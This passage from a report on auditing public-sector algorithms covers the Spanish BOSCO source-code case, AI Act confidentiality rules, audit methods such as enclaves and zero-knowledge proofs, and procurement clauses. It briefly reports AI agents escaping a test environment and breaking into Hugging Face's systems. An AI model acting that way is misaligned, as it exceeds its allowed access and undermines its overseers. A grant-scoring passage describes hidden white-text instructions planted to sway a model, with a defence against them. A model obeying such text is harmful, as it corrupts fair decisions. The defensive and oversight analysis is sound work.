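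The organisation responsible for processing the data must submit the information. When a public agency uses a vendor's tool, that organisation is often the agency, which may not have the vendor's formula. Unless its contract obliges the vendor to supply the formula, the agency may have to tell the authority that it can't explain its own decision. The judgment also concerns automated decisions, so an agency whose staff really make the decisions may owe a less detailed explanation under this provision.

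### The program that refused Spanish widows

Spain gives vulnerable households a discount on their electricity bills. The electricity company enters an applicant's details into BOSCO, a program owned by the ministry responsible for energy. BOSCO returns a yes or no, which the company has to follow. *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (Tribunal Supremo, 2025), a judgment of Spain's Supreme Court, describes the answers as green and red flags and notes that BOSCO gives no reasons when it finds an applicant ineligible.

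Civio, a non-profit that monitors Spanish public institutions, found faults in BOSCO without seeing its code. In 2018 it published its own app to help people find out whether they qualified. Eva Belmonte of Civio recalls in Canòdrom's *When the Supreme Court wakes you up from your nap* that people began calling Civio because BOSCO had refused them after the app said they qualified. Civio asked the ministry for the technical specification, the test results and the source code. Spain's transparency council ordered the ministry to release everything except the code, and Civio received a description of what the program does and a set of test cases.

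These documents showed that BOSCO automatically refused widows who had ticked the box for pensioners, even if their income was low enough for the discount. Civio argued in court that BOSCO also asked large families for a consent that the law did not require. In 2021, a lower court found the complaint about errors baseless, reasoning that when BOSCO lacked data, applicants received a request for documents rather than a refusal. This reasoning does not address Belmonte's account of the widows, who were refused.

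No one knows how many people lost money this way. Civio reported in *Being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed* (2019) that only 1.1 million of 5.5 million potential beneficiaries were receiving the discount, but it blamed the complicated procedure and poor information as well as the software.

Civio went to court to obtain the source code and lost twice. According to Civio's *The Spanish National Court again rejects opening the source code* (2024), the second ruling relied on a government report claiming that an attacker who knew the code could mine cryptocurrency on official computers or access the tax agency's data. Another report, from the National Cryptologic Centre, stated that revealing source code makes any program's weaknesses more serious.

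The Supreme Court reversed those decisions on 11 September 2025. It agreed with the government that copyright protected the code. Civio had argued that the code was in effect law, which copyright does not cover, but conceded the point at the hearing. Copyright did not settle the case, because Spain's transparency law allows a public body to rely on an exemption only where that is justified and proportionate, after weighing it against the interest in disclosure. The court reasoned that copyright exists largely to reward creators and let them recover their investment, and that the state had little to lose from disclosure because it had made BOSCO to carry out a public duty, not to sell it.

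The Tribunal Supremo accepted the lower courts' factual finding that disclosure carried a security risk. But the risk described by the Cryptologic Centre is present in any source code, and if it were enough by itself, nobody could ever obtain the code of a public program. The lower courts had not weighed that risk against anything. The code contained no applicants' data, and Spain had published the code of Radar COVID, its contact-tracing app, which also handled sensitive information. The court added that outside scrutiny can reveal weaknesses. The government had also cited economic policy, administrative supervision and the secrecy of decision-making, but the judges found no reasoning behind any of these grounds.

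The arguments for disclosure were that BOSCO decided who was eligible for a social right, gave no reasons and could repeat one mistake in thousands of cases, and that no independent authority supervised such programs. The court held that a description of the program's functions was not enough, because only the code would let Civio check exactly whether the instructions matched the law. The widows' case partly supports this. The documents were enough to reveal a rule that was wrong by design, but a specification would not show where a programmer had departed from it by mistake.

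Civio (2025) presents the ruling as applying to any algorithm that public administrations use in matters affecting citizens, but the court's wording is more cautious. The court wrote that transparency "may require, on occasion" access to source code (translated from Spanish), and the state's ownership of BOSCO weighed heavily in its decision. A court that applied the same test to a private vendor's code could reach the opposite conclusion, because a vendor has investments to recover and competitors to fear. The judgment does make it harder for an agency to refuse access merely by naming an exemption.

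Civio won the case but reported at the end of 2025 that it was still waiting for the code and planned to enforce the judgment in 2026. The delay was not unusual, as Civio had counted 324 breaches of transparency rulings by central government and 942 by regional and local bodies over about ten years. Civio's index of the case documents, *Towards transparency of automated decisions*, recorded no handover of the code as of August 2026. That month, *Hidden automated decisions for social services* (Vink, 2026) described a €25,000 grant for Civio to map non-compliance with the ruling across key sectors and prepare further cases.

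### Whether secret code is still safer

Since Civio first asked for the code in 2018, AI has made it more dangerous to publish code that nobody has checked. Current models can find unknown weaknesses in large programs and work out how to exploit them, much faster than human specialists can and often cheaply.

Keeping code secret also protects software less than it once did. AI models can probe a running service from outside, and they can analyse a copy installed on a customer's machine without the source code. BOSCO runs on the ministry's systems, which gives outsiders less to examine, so hiding its code probably still slows attackers down. But secrecy doesn't protect against a dishonest employee or a former contractor with a copy of the code.

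The agency has the code before outside attackers do, so it can run the same search, repair what it finds, and only then release the code. Attackers would be left with the weaknesses the agency missed. If nobody can make the repairs, for example because the vendor has closed and no one at the agency understands a twenty-year-old program, the agency can reasonably delay the release as long as it sets a date. But if the code is too insecure to release and the agency keeps running the program for years, the claimants' data are already at risk.

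The agency can also release only part of the program. Passwords and encryption keys do not belong in the disclosed files. The code that determines who qualifies is usually of little use to an attacker, unlike the code that handles logins and connections to other registers. Civio made a fallback request for only the eligibility code, so that it could compare the conditions with those in the law. The Tribunal Supremo granted the full request, so it did not have to decide whether partial disclosure would have been enough.

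Models also help auditors. In 2018 a small organisation needed programmers to compare an eligibility program with a government decree. It can now ask a model to list the places where the two differ, then have a lawyer check each one. The model may overlook a difference or report one that isn't there, but the lawyer no longer has to read the whole program. Disclosed code is therefore more useful to the public, and this benefit should be weighed against the greater risk.

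The argument for secrecy remains stronger for the weights of a capable language model than for BOSCO, because a vendor can't recall weights once they have been copied, whereas an agency can repair a published program and install the new version. An auditor doesn't need the weights to answer most questions about a benefits decision.

### The public, the claimant, the authority and the agency

The uses of disclosed material, and the risk to the vendor, depend on who receives it.

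| Recipient | What it can do with the material | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Look for faults that no appointed auditor thought of | The vendor loses the secret for good |
| An affected person | Contest her own result | One case cannot reveal a gap between groups |
| An authority or court | Examine the secrets, compare many cases and order changes | It needs skilled staff, and outsiders have to trust its conclusion |
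| The agency | Find the cause of a fault, warn its operators and stop using the tool | It may prefer not to publish what it finds |

BOSCO falls between the first row and the third, because the state must give the code to Civio but need not publish it. The Tribunal Supremo suggested that the state could limit the risk by forbidding Civio to circulate the code, or by imposing a duty of confidentiality about what it reads. A ban on circulating the code would still let Civio report, for example, that BOSCO wrongly refuses a certain group. A duty of confidentiality covering everything Civio learned from the code might prevent such a report, which would defeat the purpose of the order.

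None of the four cases involved an agency demanding its own vendor's secrets. Houston's school district defended ratings that it could not recalculate, and Wisconsin's courts used a score in sentencing that nobody in the courtroom could explain. Yet an agency can make the best use of such material, because it can act on a fault the same day. Disclosure to an agency also poses less commercial risk than disclosure to a competitor, though the agency's staff may leave to work for a competitor and its files may be open to information requests. An agency's access depends mostly on the contract it negotiated. The AI Act requires the vendor of a high-risk system to supply instructions for use, which include the system's level of accuracy and known risks, but not its code or weights.

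### What regulators must keep confidential under the AI Act

Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires the European Commission, the national authorities that enforce the Act, the bodies that certify high-risk systems, and anyone else involved in applying it to protect the trade secrets and other confidential business information they receive, including source code. The exceptions come from the EU's trade secrets directive and include cases where someone reveals wrongdoing to protect the public interest. Authorities may request only data strictly necessary to assess a system's risk and exercise their powers. They must store the data securely and delete them when they no longer need them.

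Under Article 74, an authority can have full access to a vendor's documentation and its training and test data. But it can demand the source code of a high-risk system only if it needs the code to assess compliance and has exhausted other tests or found them insufficient.

Strict confidentiality rules make sense because an authority that holds the code of dozens of companies is an attractive target for thieves, and vendors who expected leaks would contest every request. Confidentiality can therefore give regulators access that the public would never get. The ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet* relies on the same idea.

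One criticism of Article 78 is that it specifies what authorities must keep confidential in much more detail than what they must disclose. If an authority finds that a risk score underestimates the danger to children with disabilities, the Act lets it order a correction and warn other authorities, but Article 78 does not require it to publish a summary that affected families could use. An official who is unsure whether a finding reveals a trade secret has a reason to say nothing. Vendors can also dispute whether a request is "strictly necessary" by arguing that the authority has not yet shown why it needs a document it has never seen. The duty to delete data could make it harder to compare a tool with its earlier versions, unless the authority can show that it still needs the old data.

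Disclosure is most restricted for police, border and asylum authorities. When they are the providers of certain high-risk systems, the technical documentation stays on their premises, and only regulators' staff with the right security clearance may see it. These authorities also register their systems in a non-public part of the EU database. #ProtectNotSurveil, a coalition of digital-rights and migrants' groups, criticised that arrangement when the Act passed in 2024. Some of the secrecy is justified, since a smuggler could use the details of a border-screening tool. But it is hard to see how a smuggler would benefit from knowing that the tool exists and what its error rates are, and the people it screens often have little other way to find out.

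Article 78 might not have helped the Spanish widows. BOSCO, like the housing program, probably does not count as AI under the Act, and if it doesn't, the Act's regulators would have had no power to ask for the code.

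## Inspecting a system without publishing its secrets

Vendors object most strongly to publication, so several arrangements let a few people examine a tool while keeping most of what they read confidential. These arrangements differ mainly in who examines the tool and what they may disclose afterwards.

### Review behind closed doors

In a closed court review, the vendor gives the disputed material to the judge alone, who decides how much the other side may see. The public learns only the ruling. The claimant's lawyer has to argue about code she hasn't read, so she can't point out, for example, the line that counts pay from two paydays as a normal month's income, and few judges would find that error without help. A court can appoint an expert, but the expert will mostly answer the questions the judge thought to ask.

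American courts often use a protective order instead, which lets the opposing side's lawyers and experts read the material but forbids them to share it. New York City's medical examiner wrote a program, the Forensic Statistical Tool, to calculate how strongly a mixed DNA sample pointed to a suspect. The office would not release the code, but in 2016 a federal judge ordered it to give the code to a defendant's expert, Nathaniel Adams. He found that the program sometimes dropped part of the DNA data from its calculation. The laboratory defended the program. Adams could not explain the details publicly until October 2017, when the judge lifted the protective order at the request of the news organisation ProPublica. Until then, other defendants had little chance of learning about a finding that might have affected their cases.

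Unlike a court deciding one dispute, a regulator can hire engineers and compare thousands of cases. But it may share little of what it learns, as Article 78 of the AI Act allows. *Artificial Intelligence between Transparency and Secrecy* (Spina Alì and Yu, 2021) criticised the draft Act for favouring secrecy and proposed a scheme borrowed from medicines regulation. Outsiders could request access to the documents, and the regulator would weigh each request against the vendor's interests. An agency could then ask why a tool had failed elsewhere, although vendors would presumably contest many of the requests.

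### Auditors who sign a confidentiality agreement

Under a confidentiality agreement, the vendor gives the auditor documents, logs or access to the model. The auditor writes a full report for the vendor, and sometimes for the agency, and the vendor reviews whatever the auditor wants to publish.

The terms of a confidentiality agreement can prevent an audit. In a New Jersey murder case, the defence wanted an expert to read the code of TrueAllele, a commercial DNA program with about 170,000 lines. The vendor offered access if the expert accepted liability of $1 million for leaked details, and argued that a review at ten lines an hour would take eight and a half years. The defence objected that no expert would work on those terms. In 2021 an appeals court ordered disclosure under a protective order.

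Testing terms can also decide what readers find out. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI stated that the results of outsiders' pre-release tests were confidential or needed its prior approval. It also had the final say on what went into its system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models. If a system card doesn't mention a particular kind of fault, readers can't tell whether the testers found none or the company omitted what they found.

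### Inspection on the vendor's premises

A vendor that worries about copies can require the auditor to work at its offices, on its machines. The auditor reads what the vendor has made available and submits the report for checking before publication. Because the files stay in the building, the vendor may allow access that it would refuse remotely, for example to a model's raw reasoning text. But the vendor can also see what interests the auditor.

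OpenAI has used this arrangement more than once in 2026. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated after AI agents running on OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goyal and colleagues write that three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed beforehand, and could not query the main model involved. According to Redwood Research, the investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information.

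METR thinks a full investigation would require much more. According to The Decoder, investigators would need to run all the models involved, read complete transcripts and interview staff, which could take weeks or months. METR also thinks narrower investigations are worth doing because they establish basic facts sooner.

In November, OpenAI announced longer pilots with four outside organisations. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) give some of the terms.

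| | METR and Redwood Research, August | Transluce, from December | Apollo Research, announced in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Six days | Six weeks | Four months |
| Subject | Seven questions about one incident | OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Whether models try to subvert their alignment or controls |
| What the auditor may publish | Scope and terms; OpenAI may redact other non-public information | A report on released models only, after OpenAI has requested redactions | Public reports, including the conditions and limits of the work |

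OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce writes that its access is not comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale pointed out that no assessor could read the company's internal messages and that only two of the organisations seemed able to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for such work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

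These audits concern the safety of advanced models, not benefits decisions. But many agencies use language models from the same few companies, and a county welfare office has far less bargaining power than a well-known AI auditor.

### Redactions, independence and who pays

A right to redact audit reports is reasonable in principle, since an auditor may quote a secret unnecessarily, but some findings can be impossible to state without revealing the secret. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, 2026) that the information companies want to protect can overlap with what outsiders need to judge a model's risk, and that this leads to arguments and redactions.

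Reuters also found that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators publish, although both had publicly promised them editorial independence. Stan (2026) summarises the companies' replies in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*. Anthropic said that evaluators it has worked with before decide for themselves what to publish, but that it keeps the right to approve reports by new evaluators while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said that it usually removes only secret details and that evaluators can disclose when it has made large cuts.

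Being able to disclose the cuts matters because readers who know that evidence is missing can at least trust the conclusion less. Transluce will report which access it requested, what OpenAI refused and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions. It will also give an unredacted version to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Readers will find it harder to allow for the ban on publishing results about internal models, because they won't learn what those results were about.

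Auditors may also depend on the company for money. Anthropic has acknowledged that evaluators should not depend on payment from the company they evaluate, but it pays its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture. Transluce takes no fee from OpenAI, which covers only computing costs, equipment and workspace. But OpenAI approves Transluce's staff for the project and decides on requests for more access, and Transluce hopes to carry out a larger assessment in 2027. Even an unpaid auditor can lose the chance to do further assessments if its findings embarrass the company.

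Rules that protect secrets can weaken audits. According to Reuters, one measure under discussion would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would reduce the risk of leaks, but it would also prevent direct comparisons and leave evaluators dependent on one company for access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also includes conflict disclosures and cool-off periods among its protocols.

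For public services, it would be better if vendors paid into a common fund and a regulator chose the auditor. An agency that hires its own auditor depends less on the vendor, but it is not neutral, because it may prefer not to learn that it has wrongly refused 212 people.

### Copies held by a third party

Under an escrow agreement, the vendor deposits a copy of its software with an independent agent, who releases it if an agreed event occurs. Customers mostly use escrow in case a vendor goes bankrupt. For an audit, the agreement must also allow release when somebody disputes a result. The vendor deposits every version with its settings, and the agent checks that it can build a working program from the deposit. An auditor reruns any disputed case on the agent's premises and reports the result to the agency. In the housing case, the auditor could install release 4.2 and find the calendar-month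 setting even if the vendor had closed.

However, deposits go out of date. Google made more than 4,500 changes to its search engine in 2020, according to figures that Spina Alì and Yu cite, so a yearly deposit of a product like that would miss nearly all of its versions. A deposit can also lack something the program needs, such as the rate tables. The vendor of a large language model will probably refuse to deposit the weights, and even with them, the auditor may need expensive hardware to run the model.

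In a cheaper variant, the vendor deposits only a hash, a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. The vendor keeps the file. If it later produces a file with the same hash, the auditor knows this is the April version. However, the vendor can still say it has lost the file.

### Questions through a controlled interface

A controlled interface lets an auditor work remotely. The auditor submits test cases, or a small program to run on the vendor's data, and the interface returns only permitted results, such as a score or a count. The auditor can usually report those results but never sees the underlying code or records.

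Even simple answers can reveal a secret. Harald, the fictional waiter, had a 23 per cent chance of employment with his health impairment and 40 per cent without it. An auditor who submits both versions can calculate the weight for health:

ln(0.40 ÷ 0.60) − ln(0.23 ÷ 0.77) = −0.41 + 1.21 = 0.80

This is the 0.8 points in the vendor's secret list. Only 31 well-chosen queries would reveal every weight in an additive model with 30 yes-or-no factors, and rounding the output to whole percentages barely protects them. The vendor could return only "low", "medium" or "high", but then the auditor could no longer measure small differences between groups. Goyal and colleagues note that people have even extracted training data from larger models through ordinary queries.

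The vendor also sees the auditor's questions, so the risk of manipulated answers remains.

### A test inside protected hardware

A secure enclave is a part of a computer whose memory the hardware encrypts, so that even the machine's operator cannot read it. *Attestable Audits* (2025) uses enclaves to test a model that the auditor never sees, with software that the vendor cannot secretly alter. In simplified form, the procedure is as follows:

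1. The vendor and the auditor agree on the software that will run the test.
2. The enclave starts this software, and the hardware signs a statement containing the software's hash. Both sides check the hash and the chip manufacturer's signature.
3. The vendor encrypts its model, and the auditor encrypts the test cases, so that only the enclave can decrypt them.
4. The enclave runs the test and releases one overall result, with a signature that links it to the model, the software and the test cases.

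The auditor can publish the result, and anyone can check the signature. But the auditor can't investigate an unexpected result unless the agreed software also releases individual answers.

Enclaves can also document individual decisions. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, proposes using an enclave at a public agency that scores grant applications with a language model. Separate software would first remove hidden instructions from each application, such as white text telling the model to award full marks, and list what it had removed. The enclave would then sign a record of the time, the model's output, and hashes that identify the original file, the cleaned-up text the model read, the model and the scoring rules. An appeal board could use this record to confirm that the agency had applied the declared model and rules to the right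 application, without revealing the rules to applicants who might write to please the model.

Language models run fast enough in protected hardware for practical use, and Microsoft already offers this as a service. The main weakness is that the auditor has to trust the chip. In October 2025 researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that extracted signing keys from Intel's and AMD's protected hardware with equipment costing under $1,000. The attacker needs physical access to the machine, which a vendor has if the machine is in its own data centre. An audit that has to guard against a dishonest vendor should therefore run on a machine outside the vendor's premises.

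### A proof that reveals no weights

A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of trusted hardware. The vendor first publishes a commitment, a number that ties the vendor to one set of weights without revealing them. It can then prove that a given output came from those weights.

Suppose a benefits office uses a score to choose claims for review. The secret weights include 3 points for a recent change of address and 2 for cash earnings, and the office reviews claims with 5 points or more. This is a toy version of one method:

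1. For each weight w, the vendor picks a random number r, calculates 4ʷ × 9ʳ and publishes the remainder after division by 23. With r = 5 for the address and r = 7 for cash earnings, the remainders are 6 and 18.
2. The tool gives 5 points to a woman who has recently moved and earns cash.
3. The vendor reveals the sum of the two random numbers, 12.
4. A checker multiplies the published numbers, 6 × 18 = 108, which leaves a remainder of 16. She then calculates 4⁵ × 9¹², which also leaves 16, so the score matches the commitments.

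This works because multiplying powers of the same number adds their exponents. The checker learns the total but not how it splits, since the published 6 could also come from a weight of 4 and a random number of 9. With numbers this small, a dishonest vendor could find that alternative and later claim the weight had been 4. Real systems use numbers so large that nobody knows a practical way to do this, as long as the vendor did not choose the two base numbers.

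Someone with enough totals from different claims could still work out the weights, just as they could from an interface that gives exact answers. A more elaborate proof can hide the total and show only that it reached 5. With either proof, a claimant's adviser could confirm that the vendor used the same weights for the claimant as for everyone else. For an additive score, the calculations take a fraction of a second.

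Proving a language model's output takes far more work because the vendor has to prove billions of steps, many more complicated than addition. *zkComposer* (2026) measured an existing system, zkGPT, on a machine with 192 processor cores. A proof for 64 tokens, or about 50 words, took 147.7 seconds, about 1,560 times as long as the model took to produce the response (less than a tenth of a second). At that speed, one machine could prove 20,000 such outputs in about 34 days, which an agency could probably afford. But zkGPT was built for GPT-2, a 2019 model that is tiny by current standards.

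Proofs are getting faster to produce. *ZKTorch* (2025) reports proofs up to six times faster than with an earlier general-purpose system. zkLLM, a 2024 system, could prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. Still, Bicakci considers the cost prohibitive for models with tens of billions of parameters. *Beyond Training* (2026) says the method still needs research and development, and reports that none of the four vendors it examined offered it.

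Proving only a random sample of results avoids most of the computation needed to prove every result. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) compares the two approaches. If a vendor substitutes a cheaper model in 100 cases and has to prove a random 1 per cent of all results, the chance of catching at least one substitution is 63 per cent (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), provided the vendor can't predict which results it will have to prove. This may be enough to deter cheating, but it won't help a claimant whose own result was not in the sample.

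Proofs can cover a model's training as well as its individual outputs. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, in which the vendor commits to its training data and weights and proves that the data produced the weights. Auditors can later request calculations on both, such as a count of training records from each district. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) applies proofs to the training of language models, which is harder than proving a single output.

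### What a valid proof leaves open

An enclave would have certified the refusal in the housing case, because the program ran exactly as coded. Bicakci states explicitly that this kind of certificate does not show that a model made a good decision.

A signed test result is useful only if the test covers the right cases. If none of the 500 agreed cases involves someone paid every four weeks, the program may pass them all and still make mistakes for people paid that way. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) examines gaps in the assumptions behind such certificates, which typically prove that a hidden model is accurate or fair on a given set of test data. The auditor should choose the cases only after the vendor has committed to the weights, so that the vendor can't train the model on them.

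The methods also do not check whether the input is accurate. If the address register wrongly records that the woman has moved, the proof of her 5 points is still valid. A proof about the software cannot show whether a caseworker read the file or accepted the result in ten seconds.

For now, an agency that fears a vendor might swap or alter a model could use zero-knowledge proofs for additive scores and enclaves for language models. If it is mainly worried about a badly chosen rule, it would do better to spend the money on someone who can read the code.

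### What reaches the operator

After most of these reviews, the caseworker learns only that an independent auditor has tested the tool. She can't tell from this whether to trust the result in front of her, and the assurance may make her check it less carefully. If she asks what the auditor found, the agency may not know, because the full report went to the vendor.

The auditor can usually tell her more without revealing a secret. Anyone using the tool could observe a fault's effects, and a warning such as "unreliable for people paid every four weeks" discloses no code. The confidentiality agreement should let the auditor give staff such warnings and tell them which version was tested and which kinds of case the test left out. A signed record for each decision could also list what the software removed from a document before the model read it, so that she can check whether a page of the lease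 went missing.

Caseworkers also know things that auditors need. Von Arx said that a company's employees "help you find your blind spots". The same is true of caseworkers, but an auditor in a vendor's office will never meet them. Before the test, the agency could ask ten caseworkers for the strangest claims they have handled and add those to the auditor's cases.

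## Contracts, open models and in-house systems

An agency can get complete logs, permission to test a tool or advance notice of updates most cheaply before it signs a contract. Suppose two vendors each bid €400,000 a year for a benefits tool, and the agency wants a monthly export of all logs, which would cost the vendor €20,000 a year. Either vendor will probably agree, because refusing could lose it the contract. Two years later, the caseworkers know the tool, their letter templates exist only in the vendor's format and the agency has switched off the old system. If the agency asks for the export only then, and moving to a competitor would cost €600,000, the vendor can refuse or charge several times what the export costs, and the agency will probably stay.

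Renewal gives an agency a second, weaker chance to negotiate rights to audit and modify an AI tool. Vendors can also add AI features without a new purchase, in updates to software the agency already uses, so the original contract has to cover tools that have not been built yet.

### What vendors disclose on a form

Many American agencies begin by sending vendors a questionnaire. The GovAI Coalition, a group of state and local governments formed in 2023, publishes an AI FactSheet with 23 open-ended questions about a product's purpose, data, testing and oversight. More than 300 public bodies use it, and the coalition keeps a public registry of completed forms. For *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues scored 39 completed forms and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public bodies.

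Two researchers gave each answer a mark from 1 (little or no relevant information) to 3. Sixteen forms got the top mark for explaining the tool's purpose. On training data, 22 got the lowest mark and 10 the middle one. One vendor wrote only that its data had been "collected with proprietary methods". On performance, 21 forms reported no results, though 18 of them named a measure. Another form stated "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" but did not describe the test.

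Vendors gave several reasons for saying so little. They expected competitors to read their answers, either in the registry or through a freedom-of-information request, and one said of its methods, "that's our edge". Some could not answer fully because they had built their product on another company's language model and had never seen its training data. Others saw the form as advertising and wanted it to reach as many potential customers as possible. Not every buyer wanted technical detail either, and one public employee cared only about how a product would solve the problem.

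All the vendors interviewed had 200 employees or fewer, so the study offers little evidence about how the largest companies behave. The marks also measure what vendors disclosed, not how good their tools were. Still, vendors seem to have had little incentive to avoid vague answers, because the coalition required them to complete a form to join but checked mainly whether they had answered every question.

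Kuehnert and colleagues recommend using the form to start a conversation with the vendor, and using audits, pilots and tests to evaluate the tool. One agency employee said a vendor answered as well as it could because it trusted the agency not to use the answers against it. This suggests that a vendor may tell a buyer in confidence what it would not publish, but the agency cannot enforce such an informal exchange.

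An agency can make a vendor's accuracy claim a contractual minimum and test it on the agency's own cases. For example, a contract might require the 90 per cent accuracy a vendor claims, measured on 400 cases that reviewers have decided without seeing the tool's answers. If the tool gets 336 right, or 84 per cent, the Wilson formula gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 80 to 87 per cent. The whole interval is below 90 per cent, so the tool has missed the standard by more than chance would explain. A vendor that doubts its own figure will probably object before signing, so the agency may learn of the problem before it commits.

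### Contract terms already in use

An agency can draw on existing rules when writing such terms. In the United States, the White House budget office set rules for federal AI purchases in memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025). It applies to tenders issued from about October 2025 and to renewals of older contracts. It excludes common commercial products that include some AI, such as a word processor that corrects spelling.

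The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, followed with a standard clause. Its March 2026 draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026), covered AI systems in general. After industry objected, GSA narrowed the clause in June to language models that process government data, as the law firm Crowell & Moring explains in *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). On 1 October, Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that GSA had issued the terms ahead of formal rulemaking. They took effect on 19 October with some of the changes industry groups had requested, according to Robles (2026) in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*.

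The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a federal policy, sets out the rights a department must secure when it uses proprietary software. This table gives wording from these North American texts and some additions an agency could make.

| Term | Existing wording | Source | Worth adding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | "complete source attribution including direct links and relevant excerpts" | GSA, March draft | What the operator saw, and storage until the last appeal deadline |
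| Test access | Vendors must provide "the access and time necessary" | Vought | A test account at no extra charge |
| Outside auditors | A right to "authorize external parties to review and audit these components" | Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, 2023 text | Permission for auditors to warn staff and publish error rates |
| Notice of updates | Access to a major new version for 30 days before the old one ends | GSA, March draft | Notice of changes to the vendor's standing instructions |
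| Version pinning | Return to an earlier version if a new one misses its performance standards | Vought | A right to refuse an update until the agency has tested it |
| Modification | Government ownership of changes made specifically for it | GSA, March draft | A deadline for repairs |
| Export and exit | "open, machine-readable formats such as JSON or XML" | GSA, March draft | A trial export in the first year |

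The European Union's model contractual clauses for AI purchases, updated in March 2025, address many of the same issues for buyers in Europe. They follow the AI Act, with a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for the rest, and build on clauses the city of Amsterdam drafted for its own purchases. The full version requires the vendor to help the agency explain individual results, including which inputs would have to change to produce a different outcome. The clauses are voluntary and leave matters such as payment and liability to the rest of the contract.

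IEEE, an international association of engineers, published a procurement standard called IEEE 3119-2025. It deals more with the buying process than with contract wording, and covers defining the problem, assessing the vendor and the product, negotiating the contract, and monitoring it afterwards. The order matters because an agency that has settled its tests before inviting bids can still make them a condition of the award.

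### Where the standard terms fall short

The American memorandum's strictest requirements concern testing. Agencies must test products before choosing one, as far as practicable, and contracts must allow regular evaluation afterwards. But the memorandum only encourages agencies to require a way to return to an earlier version, and asks them to consider requiring notice of new features. An agency could therefore follow the memorandum and still have no control over updates.

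The memorandum also advises against giving vendors access to the agency's test data. An agency using a hosted tool can't fully ensure this, because the test cases have to reach the vendor's servers to produce a result. Unless the model runs in a secure enclave, the agency depends on the vendor's promise not to look at them. GSA's March draft would have let agencies run their own benchmarks on the live system at any time. It classified those benchmarks as government data, which the vendor must not use for training, and required the vendor to log and justify any human access to them.

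The draft offered agencies 30 days to evaluate a major new version and 15 for a minor one, though the vendor only had to make a "reasonable effort" to provide that time. Whether this is long enough depends on how the agency tests. A reviewer who spends 15 minutes on each of 500 reference cases needs 125 hours, or about three and a half working weeks, which fits into 30 days but not 15. If software compares the old and new results and she reads only the 20 that differ, she needs five hours. An agency can therefore manage with short notice if it has already prepared its reference cases, but probably not if it starts preparing them when the notice arrives.

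In a personal blog post, *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, Zava (2026) describes the final clause as combining notice of a model change with access to the new model and tests run by the buyer. Zava recommends the same structure to private buyers. This structure makes sense because an agency that receives only notice learns only when its evidence will go out of date.

Under the March draft's exit terms, the government would own its data, including the tool's logs, and could export them. When the contract ended, the vendor would have to delete all of this data and any customised version of the model, unless the government directed otherwise. An agency that forgot to export its logs first would lose the decision records for cases still under appeal. Owning a customised model may also be of little use, because the vendor keeps the underlying model and the customised part may not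 run without it.

The same draft's remedies were narrower than its duties. The government could suspend use of a tool until the vendor fixed a performance problem. But the vendor had to pay for removing the tool only if the agency ended the contract because the vendor had broken the "Unbiased AI Principles", which require truthful and politically neutral output. A miscalculated benefit might not have counted as a breach. The June version also required that the vendor first receive written notice and a chance to fix the problem.

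The draft let agencies request modifications but set no deadline for making them. In the housing case, every month of delay could add to the 212 similar refusals. A contract could give the vendor 20 working days to repair any fault the agency can reproduce, and let the agency withhold part of the fee if the vendor misses that deadline.

Two gaps remain even for a federal agency that uses all these terms. The narrower GSA clause covers language models, so an agency buying a risk score has to write equivalent terms itself. The memorandum forbids contract terms that stop an agency's staff from discussing the vendor's tests internally, but it does not guarantee that they may share the results with another agency or the public. State and county agencies, which employ most American caseworkers, can copy both texts but are not bound by either.

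### Canada's delivery clause and hosted models

The Canadian directive sets the strictest requirements of these texts for the software itself. Clause 6.2.4 of the 2023 version requires departments to choose a suitable licence and consider open-source software. If the licence is proprietary, clause 6.2.5 requires the vendor to deliver all released versions of the software components to the department, which must keep them safe. The government also keeps the right to access and test the components when an audit, investigation or court case requires it, and to bring in outside reviewers, with safeguards against unauthorised disclosure.

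In November 2024, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* proposed a separate clause on obtaining and safeguarding all released versions of any software component, proprietary or not. The access and audit rights would move to clause 6.2.6. Departments would also have to document overrides and use them to find and correct faults. The government's *Progress on AI in government* records that an amended directive followed on 24 June 2025, so a department drafting a contract should check the current wording and numbering.

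The directive also requires departments to publish impact assessments. It binds departments and not vendors, so a department has these rights only if it puts them in the contract.

A vendor can easily deliver a rule program or a risk score, which may fit on a memory stick. A large hosted language model with a trillion parameters would fit on an ordinary disk, since it takes up a terabyte at one byte per parameter. Running it requires a server with several expensive chips, but an agency or auditor could rent the server for a few days to investigate a disputed case.

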